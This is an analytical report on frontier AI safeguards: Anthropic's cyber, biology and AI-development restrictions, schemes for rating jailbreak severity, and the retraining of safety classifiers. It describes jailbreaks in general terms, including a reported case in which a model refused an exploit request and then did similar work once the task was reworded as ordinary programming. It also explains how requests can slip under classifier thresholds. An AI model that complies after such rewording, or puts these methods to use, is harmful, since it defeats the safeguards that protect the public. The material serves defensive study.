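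Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, complains in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that Anthropic has published too little about these attacks for outsiders to fully believe its claims. He suspects that the attackers want the models' reasoning and that developers can't completely stop them from getting it without making the models less intelligent. He would have little sympathy for Anthropic if Chinese companies were only paying for ordinary answers, even though its terms ban them. He admits that his explanation of the attacks is a guess, but his complaint about the evidence is fair. A developer that asks people to accept a restriction on safety grounds should give them evidence of the danger, especially when the restriction also protects its own product.

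### Frontier AI development

The restriction on building frontier AI caused far more anger, partly because Anthropic at first weakened the answers without telling users. The system card no longer includes the passage describing this hidden version, but Willison (2026) preserved it in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. The restriction covered work such as designing AI chips and building the infrastructure for training large models. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

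Anthropic later explained why it did this in secret. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company said that people can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said a hidden safeguard can be narrower, so it could release one quickly and expect very few false positives.

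That is a real advantage, but the drawbacks are serious. If an answer is poor, the user can't tell whether the model has failed or Anthropic has intervened, and can't complain about a mistaken block they don't know about. A researcher might also publish a worse result because of a hidden intervention. The small share of traffic affected, 0.03%, doesn't help much, because everyone who works in the area has to wonder whether their requests are included. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that critics worried about the effect on academic research and objected especially to the secrecy.

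Anthropic agreed the day after the launch to make the restriction visible. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). The spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the new classifiers. On 11 June the company rewrote the passage in the system card to reflect the change.

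Anthropic kept the restriction. The support page still lists a narrow set of restricted tasks for both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, including work on infrastructure for training across many machines, AI chip design, and kernels (the low-level programs that run on those chips). Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but would rather Anthropic had dropped the whole category.

Anthropic has given several justifications for this restriction. Besides its general worry about the pace of AI development, it says in the system card that it fears helping other developers build systems as risky as its own without equally good safeguards. It also points out that its terms already forbid customers from using Claude to build competing models. In *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports a national security argument from a spokesperson, who said that the United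 States and its allies lead in advanced chips and the software that runs on them, and that Claude shouldn't help adversaries catch up.

Each of these reasons would support a somewhat different restriction. If the danger comes from foreign adversaries, an American university could be exempt. If it comes from developers with poor safeguards, a careful competitor could be exempt. If the reason is commercial, a ban on building competing models would cover both. The actual restriction depends on the type of work, so it fits the commercial reason at least as well as the others. A classifier can't tell a university from a foreign laboratory, but Anthropic accepts vetted users in cybersecurity and biology for that reason.

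### What other developers have written down

Other large developers have published criteria too, though most concern the point at which a model becomes dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) collects the cyber thresholds of six member companies, as they stood in January. They come from documents such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which set out how a company will manage severe risks. In the table below, a "zero-day" is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

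| Developer | What a model must be able to do to reach the threshold |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove existing obstacles to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice |
| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit zero-days in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |
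| Google DeepMind | Give enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale |
| Anthropic | Significantly improve or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Amazon | Enable a moderately skilled person to find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation, beyond what public tools allow |
| Microsoft, High | Meaningfully help a person of low to medium skill to carry out highly disruptive attacks |
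| Microsoft, Critical | Meaningfully help a low-skilled person to find and exploit major flaws, or help well-resourced experts to attack hardened targets in new ways |
| Meta | Break into a well-protected company network unaided, exploit critical zero-days before defenders can patch them, or cause widespread economic damage through fraud |

The forum sees a consensus forming around two dangers: a model that gives a person with little expertise substantial help with a sophisticated attack, and a model that can carry out a whole attack by itself. Almost every company also treats the discovery of zero-day exploits as a major step. The case of the Anthropic engineers who woke up to a working exploit is an example of the first danger. It is also partly an example of the second, since the model had worked through the night without them.

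Providers' thresholds differ, which could affect what each one blocks. Meta counts large-scale fraud as a cyber danger, while Anthropic leaves most fraud out of its cyber classifiers. Amazon compares a model with the tools already available to the public, much as Anthropic does for vulnerability finding. Google DeepMind's wording contains no such comparison and leaves much to interpretation. The forum observes that the frameworks mostly cover what low-skilled attackers could do and generally contain little about highly skilled, well-resourced ones. Microsoft's upper threshold is an exception, and Anthropic's biology restriction was partly a response to well-resourced groups.

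A threshold alone doesn't determine whether a classifier should block a particular request, so the forum recommends threat modelling, which means working out in advance how an attack would unfold and where a model's help would matter most. Suppose an attacker can easily collect information about a company and buy a list of its employees' addresses, but doesn't know how to use a flaw in its software to break in. The model's developer should then concentrate on blocking help with the exploit, because blocking help with the other steps would inconvenience legitimate users without stopping many attacks. Anthropic's treatment of exploit development follows the same logic. Its four classes go further than anything in the forum's comparison by connecting the general danger to tasks a user might request.

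The thresholds also leave a lot to judgement. Companies speak of "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, where uplift is the help a model gives beyond what a person could get elsewhere. The forum admits that nobody has agreed how much uplift is significant. It says each developer therefore has to decide for itself, which makes companies' decisions harder to compare. It recommends combining several kinds of test, but says it is still unclear which combination would show that a model has crossed a threshold.

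Anthropic's decisions show that restrictions can be only loosely tied to risk thresholds. In the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers because it has not seen the model develop new kinds of attack and operate entirely by itself. It still restricts the model's cyber skills, as it restricted biology for a model it judged to be below CB-2. By OpenAI's criteria, a model that finds flaws in fully patched software and takes control of some of it would arguably count as High. The two companies might still block similar requests, but nobody could predict that from the names of their risk levels.

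### Commercial interest

Critics object that the companies decide these restrictions by themselves and have a financial stake in them. The AI-development restriction is their best example. In an article published while Anthropic was preparing to go public, Goldman quotes Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser. Ball thought the hidden version of this restriction would strengthen the suspicion that companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, was concerned about medical research that depends on AI and thought the policy concentrated the most useful capabilities in too few hands.

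Jeremy Howard, who heads the non-profit research group Fast.ai, pointed out that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own AI research. He argued that if the worry is the pace of AI development, the leading company should stop using its top model for such work and let everyone else have it. He claimed that the frontier would then, by definition, stand still, though this would not last long, because competitors could use the model to catch up and then overtake the leader. But he is right that the restriction does not reduce Anthropic's own contribution to the pace. Anthropic's argument works only if its safeguards are better than those of the developers it holds back, and Anthropic is not a neutral judge of whether they are.

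Lambert found the cyber and biology limits frustrating though consistent, but he described the hidden limit on AI work as "market entrenchment". He asked why Anthropic didn't use a visible classifier for AI research, as it did elsewhere. When Anthropic switched to one, he gave it credit for the quick change but thought the damage to trust would remain.

There is a good defence of the restriction as a business decision. A company has every right not to help its competitors, and few people would expect it to. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Anthropic says that bans on using a model to build competing ones are standard in the industry. But this does not show that the restriction makes anyone safer, and Anthropic invited people to confuse business reasons with safety reasons by presenting the restriction among its safeguards.

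Commercial interest can also push a company towards blocking less. Mistaken blocks annoy paying customers, and the biology restriction prevented Fable 5 from being used in professional drug development, a field in which Anthropic hopes AI will do the most good. A company that cared only about revenue would probably have left more of biology open. But it might also have released the model as early as it could, and Anthropic admits that it made the initial biology block so broad because it wanted an early release. Its financial interests therefore don't explain every restriction, but they did influence when users got the model and how many harmless questions the model blocked at first.

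Anthropic consulted experts inside and outside the company before it narrowed the biology restriction, and it has asked for criticism of its cyber list, including from governments and academics. Public criticism also led it to quickly reverse its policy on hidden limits, but the criticism worked because the system card disclosed the policy and because the people affected were influential and had large audiences online. A small laboratory whose requests about snake venom keep falling back to Opus 5 has far less leverage, and Anthropic currently decides whether to listen to its complaints.

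## How the severity of a jailbreak is rated

When someone reports a way past a guardrail, the developer has to decide how urgently to respond, and a government may have to decide whether to step in. In June 2026 they had no agreed way to make these decisions. Anthropic thought the Amazon report was minor, while the US government thought it was serious enough for export controls. Without a common measure of severity, it was hard to tell whether they disagreed about what the model had done, how easily an attacker could repeat it, or how much it mattered when other models could do the same.

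Anthropic hopes a shared standard will help developers decide which findings to deal with first, release strong models more safely, and describe risks to governments and other companies in consistent terms. Ranking jailbreaks is useful mainly because developers can't fix them all at once. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a newsletter article on the lessons of software security, cites a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that some prompt will get through any finite set of guardrails. As the article describes it, the proof doesn't cover how much harm such a prompt could do or how many people could use it, which a severity rating is meant to estimate.

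### Anthropic's draft scale

At the start of July, Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The five levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. If each level were four times as serious as the one below, for example, a critical jailbreak would be 64 times as serious as a low one.

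An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes. The first two concern what an attacker gains, and the other two concern how soon the jailbreak could cause trouble.

| Axis | What scores low | What scores high |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker could already do this with existing tools (0) | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences if misused (4) |
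| Breadth of capability gain | The technique works on a single vulnerability (0) | The same technique works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | A single prompt works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret (0) | The technique is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

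If the capability gain is zero, the scoring ends there and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise the assessor adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level. Anthropic lets assessors raise this level if the calculation seems to understate the danger, but never lower it. It gives three examples of reasons to raise it: the jailbreak produced something alarming in itself, such as a new and critical flaw in widely deployed software; no fix is available in the near term; and the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with other jailbreaks that haven't been fixed.

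Capability gain and ease of weaponization are easy to confuse because both involve skill, but the first is about skill in hacking and the second is about skill in handling language models. A jailbreak that produces exploits that would impress an expert, but only after a week of prompting by someone who knows the model well, would score high on capability gain and low on ease. A one-sentence prompt that anyone can paste in to get crude malware would score low on capability gain and high on ease.

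The quality of the output also affects the capability gain. If a model reports a hundred flaws and only five are real, someone has to pick out the five, and that takes much of the expertise the model was supposed to replace. Anthropic therefore rates the capability gain lower when a technique produces many false alarms.

Adding the scores makes sense if they are roughly logarithmic, as Anthropic's description of the levels suggests. Suppose the risk from a jailbreak is the extra harm it allows in each attack multiplied by the number of attacks it makes possible. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. This model also explains why capability gain needs a special rule. If a jailbreak adds no harm to any attack, the product is zero however many people use it, but the sum of the scores could still be large, so the calculation ends if capability gain scores zero. The same rule would be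 wrong for breadth, since a jailbreak that works on only one vulnerability can still do harm.

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes two of Anthropic's examples from opposite ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4. An SQL injection example taken from common tutorials, which shows an old trick for slipping commands into a website's database, is rated CJS-0.

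Discoverability is the least settled of the axes. Mitchell describes an intermediate level, between public techniques and those that need specialist work, for techniques that testers could find with standard effort. But a technique can be secret without being hard to find. If a researcher finds a simple trick and reports it in confidence, the draft supports either a score of zero, because the reporter is trustworthy, or a full score, because anyone else could find the trick next week. The full score seems safer, since the developer can't control who else is looking. A leak can also raise a jailbreak's severity overnight, which gives developers an honest reason to want confidentiality, though they also have a less honest reason to want it, since it keeps scores low.

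### The same flaw in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, which many Java programs use to log their activity. According to IBM's *What is Log4Shell?*, attackers could use the flaw to run virtually any code on an affected system, and an estimated 10% of all digital assets were vulnerable. Oracle noted in its security alert that attackers didn't need to log in.

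Anthropic imagines three scenarios in which a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell. The model does the same thing in each, and only the available alternatives change. In two of them, the date is December 2021 and no other tool or model can find the flaw, so the jailbreak gives an attacker something extremely valuable. In the third, the model finds it today, when Log4Shell is famous and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

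Log4Shell still has a score of 10.0, the maximum, on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard scale for software flaws. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) explains that the base metrics in CVSS describe characteristics of a flaw that don't change over time. A company still running an old version of Log4j is in as much danger as before and should fix the flaw immediately. But blocking Fable 5 from finding the flaw would do little to protect that company, because attackers can find it with an ordinary scanner. CJS can give a very different score from CVSS because it rates the jailbreak rather than the flaw.

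Most real cases will be less clear-cut than this. Another model might find a flaw once in twenty attempts where the jailbroken one finds it every time, or an existing tool might do the job for a hundred times the price. Mitchell reports that a jailbreak can also count as severe if it materially reduces the expertise, time or resources that a harmful task requires. An assessor can therefore give a zero only if another model or tool can do the task about as cheaply and reliably.

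### How the Amazon report might score

The researchers got Fable 5 to find several flaws and demonstrate an exploit for one by describing the work as ordinary programming. This is how the report might score on Anthropic's scale:

| Axis | Evidence | Plausible score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | By Anthropic's account, all eight other models it tested could produce the exploit demonstration | Zero, if only the outputs in the report count |
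| Breadth | The technique worked on several flaws, but there is only one known exploit | Above zero, but fairly low |
| Ease of weaponization | Rewording the request took little skill, but the researchers needed several manual steps to get working scripts | Somewhere in the middle |
| Discoverability | Amazon didn't publish the details, but other people could easily think of describing the task this way | Low for secrecy or high for simplicity |

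Only the capability gain score is based on a comparative test, which Anthropic ran itself. The other scores are judgements. Anthropic's results would put capability gain at zero, which makes the report CJS-0 whatever the other scores are.

It is unclear whether the assessor should score a jailbreak's outputs or its technique. A severity score of zero is reasonable for the outputs in the report but unproven for the technique, because nobody has published a test of the technique on harder tasks.

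It would also help to know how dangerous the demonstration was. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a study of how to measure dual-use cyber risks in language models, grades a model's output by what it enables and how much work remains before it can do damage. The lowest of its four levels is for code that only shows a flaw is real, for example by crashing the program. Turning such code into a weapon would take an expert and major new research. Code that gives an attacker a clearly dangerous foothold, such as access to a company's internal network, is rated as more serious even if it still needs further engineering. Moussouris described scripts for testing repairs, which suggests the lowest level. Anthropic described code that showed how to exploit the flaw, which could rate higher.

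Anthropic published its comparison with other models 18 days after the government's order, so even if the scale had existed on 12 June, any score for capability gain that day would have been partly a guess. Developers could shorten this delay by keeping up-to-date results for widely available models on a standard set of tasks, ready to compare with a new report.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

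In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, a system meant for use across companies. Tom's Hardware found it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but could not confirm whether Anthropic had helped write it. An assessor gives four scores from 0 to 3, grouped into severity (how serious the jailbreak is) and likelihood (how easy it is to find and use). The total determines a final rating from low to critical.

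| | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models or tools | Attacks about as capable as those of a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target and can't be adapted | Works in at least two unrelated areas, such as finding flaws and writing malware, without a redesign |
| Ease of deployment | A highly knowledgeable person has to steer the model | A novice can launch an automated attack with little effort |
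| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending on computing, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

Tom's Hardware reports that capability gain acts as both a floor and a ceiling for the remaining scores. This should limit the rating of a jailbreak that adds little capability and raise the rating of one that adds a lot. If the scores were simply added, a widely known jailbreak that adds almost nothing could total 10 out of 12, with 1 for capability gain and 3 for each of the other criteria. A jailbreak that fully restores one dangerous skill but is very hard to find and use could total only 3, all of it for capability gain.

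Anthropic's draft caps the severity rating only when a jailbreak provides no capability gain at all. An assessor can raise the rating of an obscure but powerful jailbreak, but can't lower the rating of a popular but weak one. This is cautious, though a developer with many reports to handle could waste time on well-known but weak jailbreaks.

On the forum's capability-gain score, a 0 means that the jailbreak offers nothing beyond existing tools, and a 3 means that it restores most of what the model can do without safeguards. These definitions don't conflict for a model far ahead of its rivals, but a complete jailbreak of a model that is no better than its rivals would seem to meet both. It would presumably score 0, since the forum wants the framework to cover only capabilities beyond what attackers can already get.

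Tom's Hardware gives the example of a denial-of-service attack, which floods a website with traffic until it stops working. Attackers can already buy these on the black market, so a model that carries one out helps them little unless its attack is better than what they could buy. A score of zero means that developers should handle the jailbreak through their ordinary policies and existing security ratings, though the forum stresses that it can still be harmful. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the forum plans to test version 1.0 on different jailbreaks while it collects comments.

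### When rivals catch up

In both frameworks, a jailbreak matters only if it gives attackers more than they could get elsewhere. This helps a developer with limited staff concentrate on fixes that would take something away from attackers.

A jailbreak's rating can fall because the alternatives keep improving. Suppose a jailbreak of Fable 5 is rated high in July, and in September another company releases an unguarded model with the same skill. The jailbreak's rating would fall to zero, although attackers would be better equipped than before. The new rating would correctly reflect the value of repairing Fable 5 but badly understate the overall danger. One careless release could also lower the ratings of similar jailbreaks of every other company's models.

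Models with guardrails make the comparison even harder. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions to find what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak each one into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. If one of them is cheap to jailbreak, a determined attacker can in practice use its dangerous skills, so the comparison should probably include them.

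But this can lead two developers to each dismiss a jailbreak because of the other's model. Suppose companies A and B have equally strong models, and each model has a jailbreak for the same kind of attack. A rates its jailbreak as zero because attackers could use B's model, and B does the same because they could use A's. Each is right that fixing its own model alone would achieve little, yet if both fixed their models, attackers would lose the capability. A shared framework can avoid this mistake only if assessors consider such jailbreaks together, because separate assessments would repeat it even with identical scoring rules.

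CVSS offers a partial solution because it separates a flaw's lasting characteristics from those that change, such as whether a patch exists. A jailbreak could likewise have one rating for how dangerous the unlocked skill is and another for how much it adds to the tools available today. If a rival released a model with the same skill, only the second rating would fall. A developer could use that rating to decide what to repair first, and a government could use the danger rating to track the danger across the industry.

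### Choosing the comparison

So far, the developer whose model has the jailbreak has mostly decided which models and tools count as available, how many attempts each gets and how close their results must come to the jailbroken model's. Anthropic's ban on lowering a rating does little to stop a developer that wants a low one, because the ban applies only after the assessor has added up the scores. The developer could already have chosen a comparison that makes the capability gain zero.

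Even people with no model to defend can disagree about what attackers could get from other models. *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, by mtslive, recounts how the AI analyst Zvi Mowshowitz flatly rejected a Wall Street Journal article's claim that China had matched Anthropic in cybersecurity. Many jailbreaks of Fable 5 would add little to what Chinese models offer attackers if the newspaper was right, but could be serious if Mowshowitz was.

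Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a jailbreak with the top grade at one company might cause little concern at another. They support Anthropic's scale and want other developers to help extend the work to other catastrophic risks. They propose an appeals process in which a company could overrule the independent expert only with its leadership's approval, and such decisions would appear in published statistics. This would reveal a habit of generous comparisons, though it wouldn't settle what counts as an available tool.

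Resilient Cyber would prefer an outside body to maintain the framework, because people will doubt the credibility of companies that own the scale used to rate their own products. The article favours OWASP, a software security organisation that is already developing a broader AI Vulnerability Scoring System, then at version 0.8. The writer, a founding member of that project, admits to being biased. The project's other founding members include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NIST and the US National Security Agency, so moving the framework there would reduce the companies' influence but not remove it.

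It's also possible to rate jailbreaks without looking at other tools at all. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* uses this formula:

Score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3R + 0.3F)

V is the share of vendors whose models the jailbreak affects, M is the share of models it affects, R is the share of subjects it can be adapted to, and F is the average fidelity of the answers. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works in two of three subjects, and has a fidelity of 80%. Its score is 10 × (0.15 + 0.105 + 0.2 + 0.24) = 6.95.

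Outsiders could check most of these numbers by running the jailbreak themselves. The formula also gives weight to jailbreaks that work on several companies' models, which developers are tempted to excuse because their competitors' models are vulnerable too. But the score would be the same whether the answers contained a textbook exercise or a previously unknown flaw. It measures how well a technique defeats safeguards, which is useful, but it doesn't measure how much an attacker gains. Relative uplift is a better guide to the attacker's gain, provided someone other than the developer can check the comparison.

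### Small gains that add up

An attack usually takes several steps, and a little help with each can make a large difference overall. Suppose an attack has five steps and the attacker has a 60% chance of completing each. The chance of completing all five is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If a jailbroken model raises the chance at each step to 70%, the overall chance becomes 0.7⁵, or about 17%. An assessor who looked at only one step would see a modest improvement, even though the attacker is now more than twice as likely to succeed.

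Anthropic's draft covers part of this problem. It counts breadth partly because a technique that works on many tasks is more likely to help with every step of an attack, and it allows a higher rating when several open jailbreaks are worse together. But it leaves a gap when an assessor rounds a small gain at each step down to zero, because the scoring then ends before breadth is considered. It is unclear from the draft whether the assessor could still raise the rating at that point. It would be safer to give a zero only after comparing the whole attack with and without the jailbroken model, at least when the technique works on more than one step.

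Gains in speed can add up in the same way. An expert might be able to do everything the model does, but only for one target at a time. Anthropic's scale can account for the added speed because its top score for capability gain includes jailbreaks that significantly accelerate experts. A test that records only whether other models can complete a task would not measure it.

### What happened with CVSS

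Anthropic cites CVSS as a model for its framework, but security teams have learned not to rely on CVSS alone. Research cited by Resilient Cyber found that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced its CVSS-based repair rules with a decision procedure that considers more of the circumstances.

A severity score leaves out whether attackers are using the flaw. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System was designed to fill this gap for software by estimating the probability that someone will exploit a given flaw within the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, organisations that use it can reduce risk by the same amount with an eighth of the repair work. None of the four axes in either jailbreak framework records actual use. The US government suspected that a Chinese-linked group had used the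 technique in the Amazon report. If it was right, that would have been a strong reason to act quickly, but it would not have changed the capability gain. A prediction system for jailbreaks would need data on real attempts, most of which is in the developers' records.

The harm also depends on what the model is connected to. Resilient Cyber contrasts a customer-service chatbot with a model that can act by itself on a company's live systems, where the same jailbreak could do far more damage. Kumari reports that Microsoft similarly advises judging an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data, rather than by the technique alone. CVSS has environmental metrics for such differences in setup, but Resilient Cyber notes that most organisations never adjusted their scores. A developer rating a jailbreak can't know how every customer has set up the model, so a customer whose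 AI agents can change live systems may need to treat a jailbreak as urgent even if the developer has rated it low.

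## How a classifier or routing rule is extended

To close a reported gap, a developer can restrict particular users, change how its classifiers treat requests, or retrain the underlying model. The quickest changes take effect almost immediately but are crude. Slower ones can be more precise, but even these may miss the next variation on the same misuse.

### Suspending accounts, moving thresholds and rerouting requests

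Suspending an account stops one user without changing the classifiers. It suits cases where the account is the problem, such as a stolen login or a network of accounts set up to copy a model. But other users can still exploit the same gap in the classifiers, and the suspended user may return under another name. Restricting users also requires the developer to know who they are. The export controls in June barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic cut off access for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

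Lowering a classifier's threshold catches requests that it already scored as somewhat suspicious, but many jailbreaks work because they score close to zero. To stop a disguised request that scores only 0.05 out of 1, the developer would have to block everything else above that score, including a great deal of ordinary work. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study of how to train these systems, reports that a prototype designed and tuned above all to resist attacks refused about 44% of traffic from Claude.ai, the company's chat service.

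Routing rules determine which classifiers check a request and what happens if one flags it. A developer could send every request involving a compiled binary to a stricter classifier. It can also change where flagged requests go, as Anthropic did when it switched the fallback for biology questions from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. Users whose requests are flagged then get a better answer, and the classifier still catches the same requests. Some changes call for a more robust classifier, as when Anthropic made its hidden limits on AI development visible.

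### Rewriting a policy that the classifier reads

Editing the written rules does not change an ordinary classifier until the developer retrains it. People label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe according to the rules, and the classifier learns whatever distinguishes the two groups. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that such a classifier has no direct access to the policy and must infer it from the examples.

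Gpt-oss-safeguard is a pair of downloadable language models that judge text against a policy written by the developer. The model receives the policy with each piece of text, reasons about whether the text breaks it, and returns its decision and reasoning. To restrict a new behaviour, the developer adds it to the policy, and the change applies from the next request. A gaming forum could start catching posts about cheating this way without first collecting examples. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced protections for teenagers in the same form, as text to put in the model's prompt. The wording of a policy matters a great deal, and OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, prepared with the online-safety group ROOST, advises on how to phrase policies and how long to make them.

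OpenAI first developed the approach for its own products, in a tool called Safety Reasoner. It trained the tool with rewards for matching human experts' judgements about whether content broke a policy. OpenAI says it can update a policy in Safety Reasoner faster than it could retrain a classifier. When OpenAI launches a model, it often begins with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks in practice.

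This flexibility takes a lot of computing power. In some launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of the total. To save time and money, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content on sensitive subjects such as biology, and Safety Reasoner reviews only that content. OpenAI sometimes runs the review in the background while the user is getting an answer, which avoids delay, but some harmful text could appear before the system intervenes.

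OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, and may be the better choice for complex risks. Sharma and colleagues found a similar advantage with older models. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet written instructions for spotting chemical-weapons requests, either on their own, with room to reason, or with 32 worked examples. A classifier they trained from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku blocked more jailbreaks than Sonnet did in any of these setups, refused fewer ordinary requests and cost less to run. However, unlike OpenAI's Safety Reasoner, Sonnet wasn't trained specifically to apply policies, so the gap may well be smaller now.

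A developer could cover a new behaviour by editing a policy on the day it is reported, then train a faster and more accurate classifier once it has enough examples.

### Retraining a classifier

Anthropic writes a classifier constitution, a set of rules about what to flag and what to allow, and uses language models to generate training examples from it. When the company changes the rules, it can generate new examples to match.

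The work begins with writing the new rule and its exceptions. In the constitution that Sharma and colleagues published for chemical weapons, the rules about what to flag cover acquiring, producing and dispersing certain restricted chemicals. The rules about what to allow cover everyday topics such as common medicines, cooking chemistry and school experiments. They also cover crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as counterfeiting money, so that the classifier learns to flag chemical weapons content rather than anything that sounds criminal.

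These exceptions protect legitimate users and also help catch attacks. Adding training examples based on the "allow" rules improved the classifiers' robustness by over 40%, probably because a developer will accept only so many mistaken blocks. If a classifier confuses cleaning products with weapons, the developer has to raise the threshold to let harmless questions through, which also lets more attacks through.

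Next, the developer generates examples of what the rules allow and what they prohibit. At Anthropic, a language model that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests writes questions that fit each rule, along with harmful and harmless answers, and another model removes any refusals. To vary the examples, Anthropic then translates them, paraphrases them and combines them with known jailbreak techniques. The developer can also apply a newly reported technique to many different requests at this stage.

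Poor training examples can make a classifier worse. For the chemical-weapons classifier, the researchers left out a set of attacks generated by a language model because the supposedly harmless examples in the set were too similar to the forbidden ones and made the training data noisier.

The developer then trains one or more classifiers on the examples. Sharma and colleagues trained two, one for the user's input and one for the model's output. The output classifier gives a score after every token (a word or part of a word), so that the system can stop a harmful answer partway through. Its training minimises this quantity:

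L = λ · L_NTP + Σ L_BCE(y, p(y = 1 | t₁, …, t_T′)), summed over T′ = 1 to T

Here T is the number of tokens in the complete answer, and y is 1 if that answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. p is the classifier's estimate of y after the first T′ tokens, and L_BCE grows as p gets further from y. L_NTP measures how well the classifier still predicts the next token, as an ordinary language model does. Including L_NTP helps prevent overfitting, and λ sets its weight.

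In use, the system acts on the highest score so far, because it can't take back a decision to stop an answer. But training on the highest score alone can be unstable, so the researchers started with each token's separate score and moved gradually to the highest score so far over the first three quarters of training.

Before deploying the new classifier, the developer has to test it on old cases as well as new ones. Retraining can improve overall results while making the classifier much worse against one kind of attack, so Sharma and colleagues recommend keeping a set of tests to detect this. They also recommend testing on real traffic to make sure the classifier remains practical.

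These tests also help the developer set the threshold. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their two classifiers and chose the one that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding fixed limits on mistaken blocks. For example, the classifiers could raise the refusal rate by at most half a percentage point on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations.

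A developer can then test the classifier on live traffic without letting it block anything, to find out how many requests it would block once deployed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's follow-up to the 2025 study, reports a month-long trial of this kind on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the classifier flagged 0.05% of the traffic.

The developer still has to watch for errors after deployment. In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues reduced false positives by adding exceptions for topics that an earlier classifier had blocked too often and retraining it. Errors can also come from outside the classifier. During their tests, a bug let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer, which made it appear that someone had found a universal jailbreak.

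In the first of the 2025 study's two tests of the method, researchers invited 405 people to attack the prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. This result is less impressive because the prototype had a very high refusal rate.

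The second test used the more practical chemical-weapons classifiers and a large set of automated attacks. With the classifiers, the model blocked over 95% of the attacks, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

### The cyber classifier of June and the biology classifier of August

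Anthropic had a new cyber classifier ready 18 days after the government's order of 12 June. In that time it also reviewed the Amazon report with the government and Amazon, so training the classifier may have taken much less time. Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's cyber safeguards in the month before launch. A smaller company might take longer.

Anthropic says it trained the classifier to target the behaviour in the report, and that the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company's post doesn't describe the training examples or mention any change to the constitution. Fable 5 had refused the original request and then done similar work under another description, so the existing rule probably covered the behaviour already, and the classifier mainly needed examples of the new wording. Anthropic also says the new classifier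 flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Either it learned to treat some features of ordinary programming as suspicious, or Anthropic lowered the threshold, or both.

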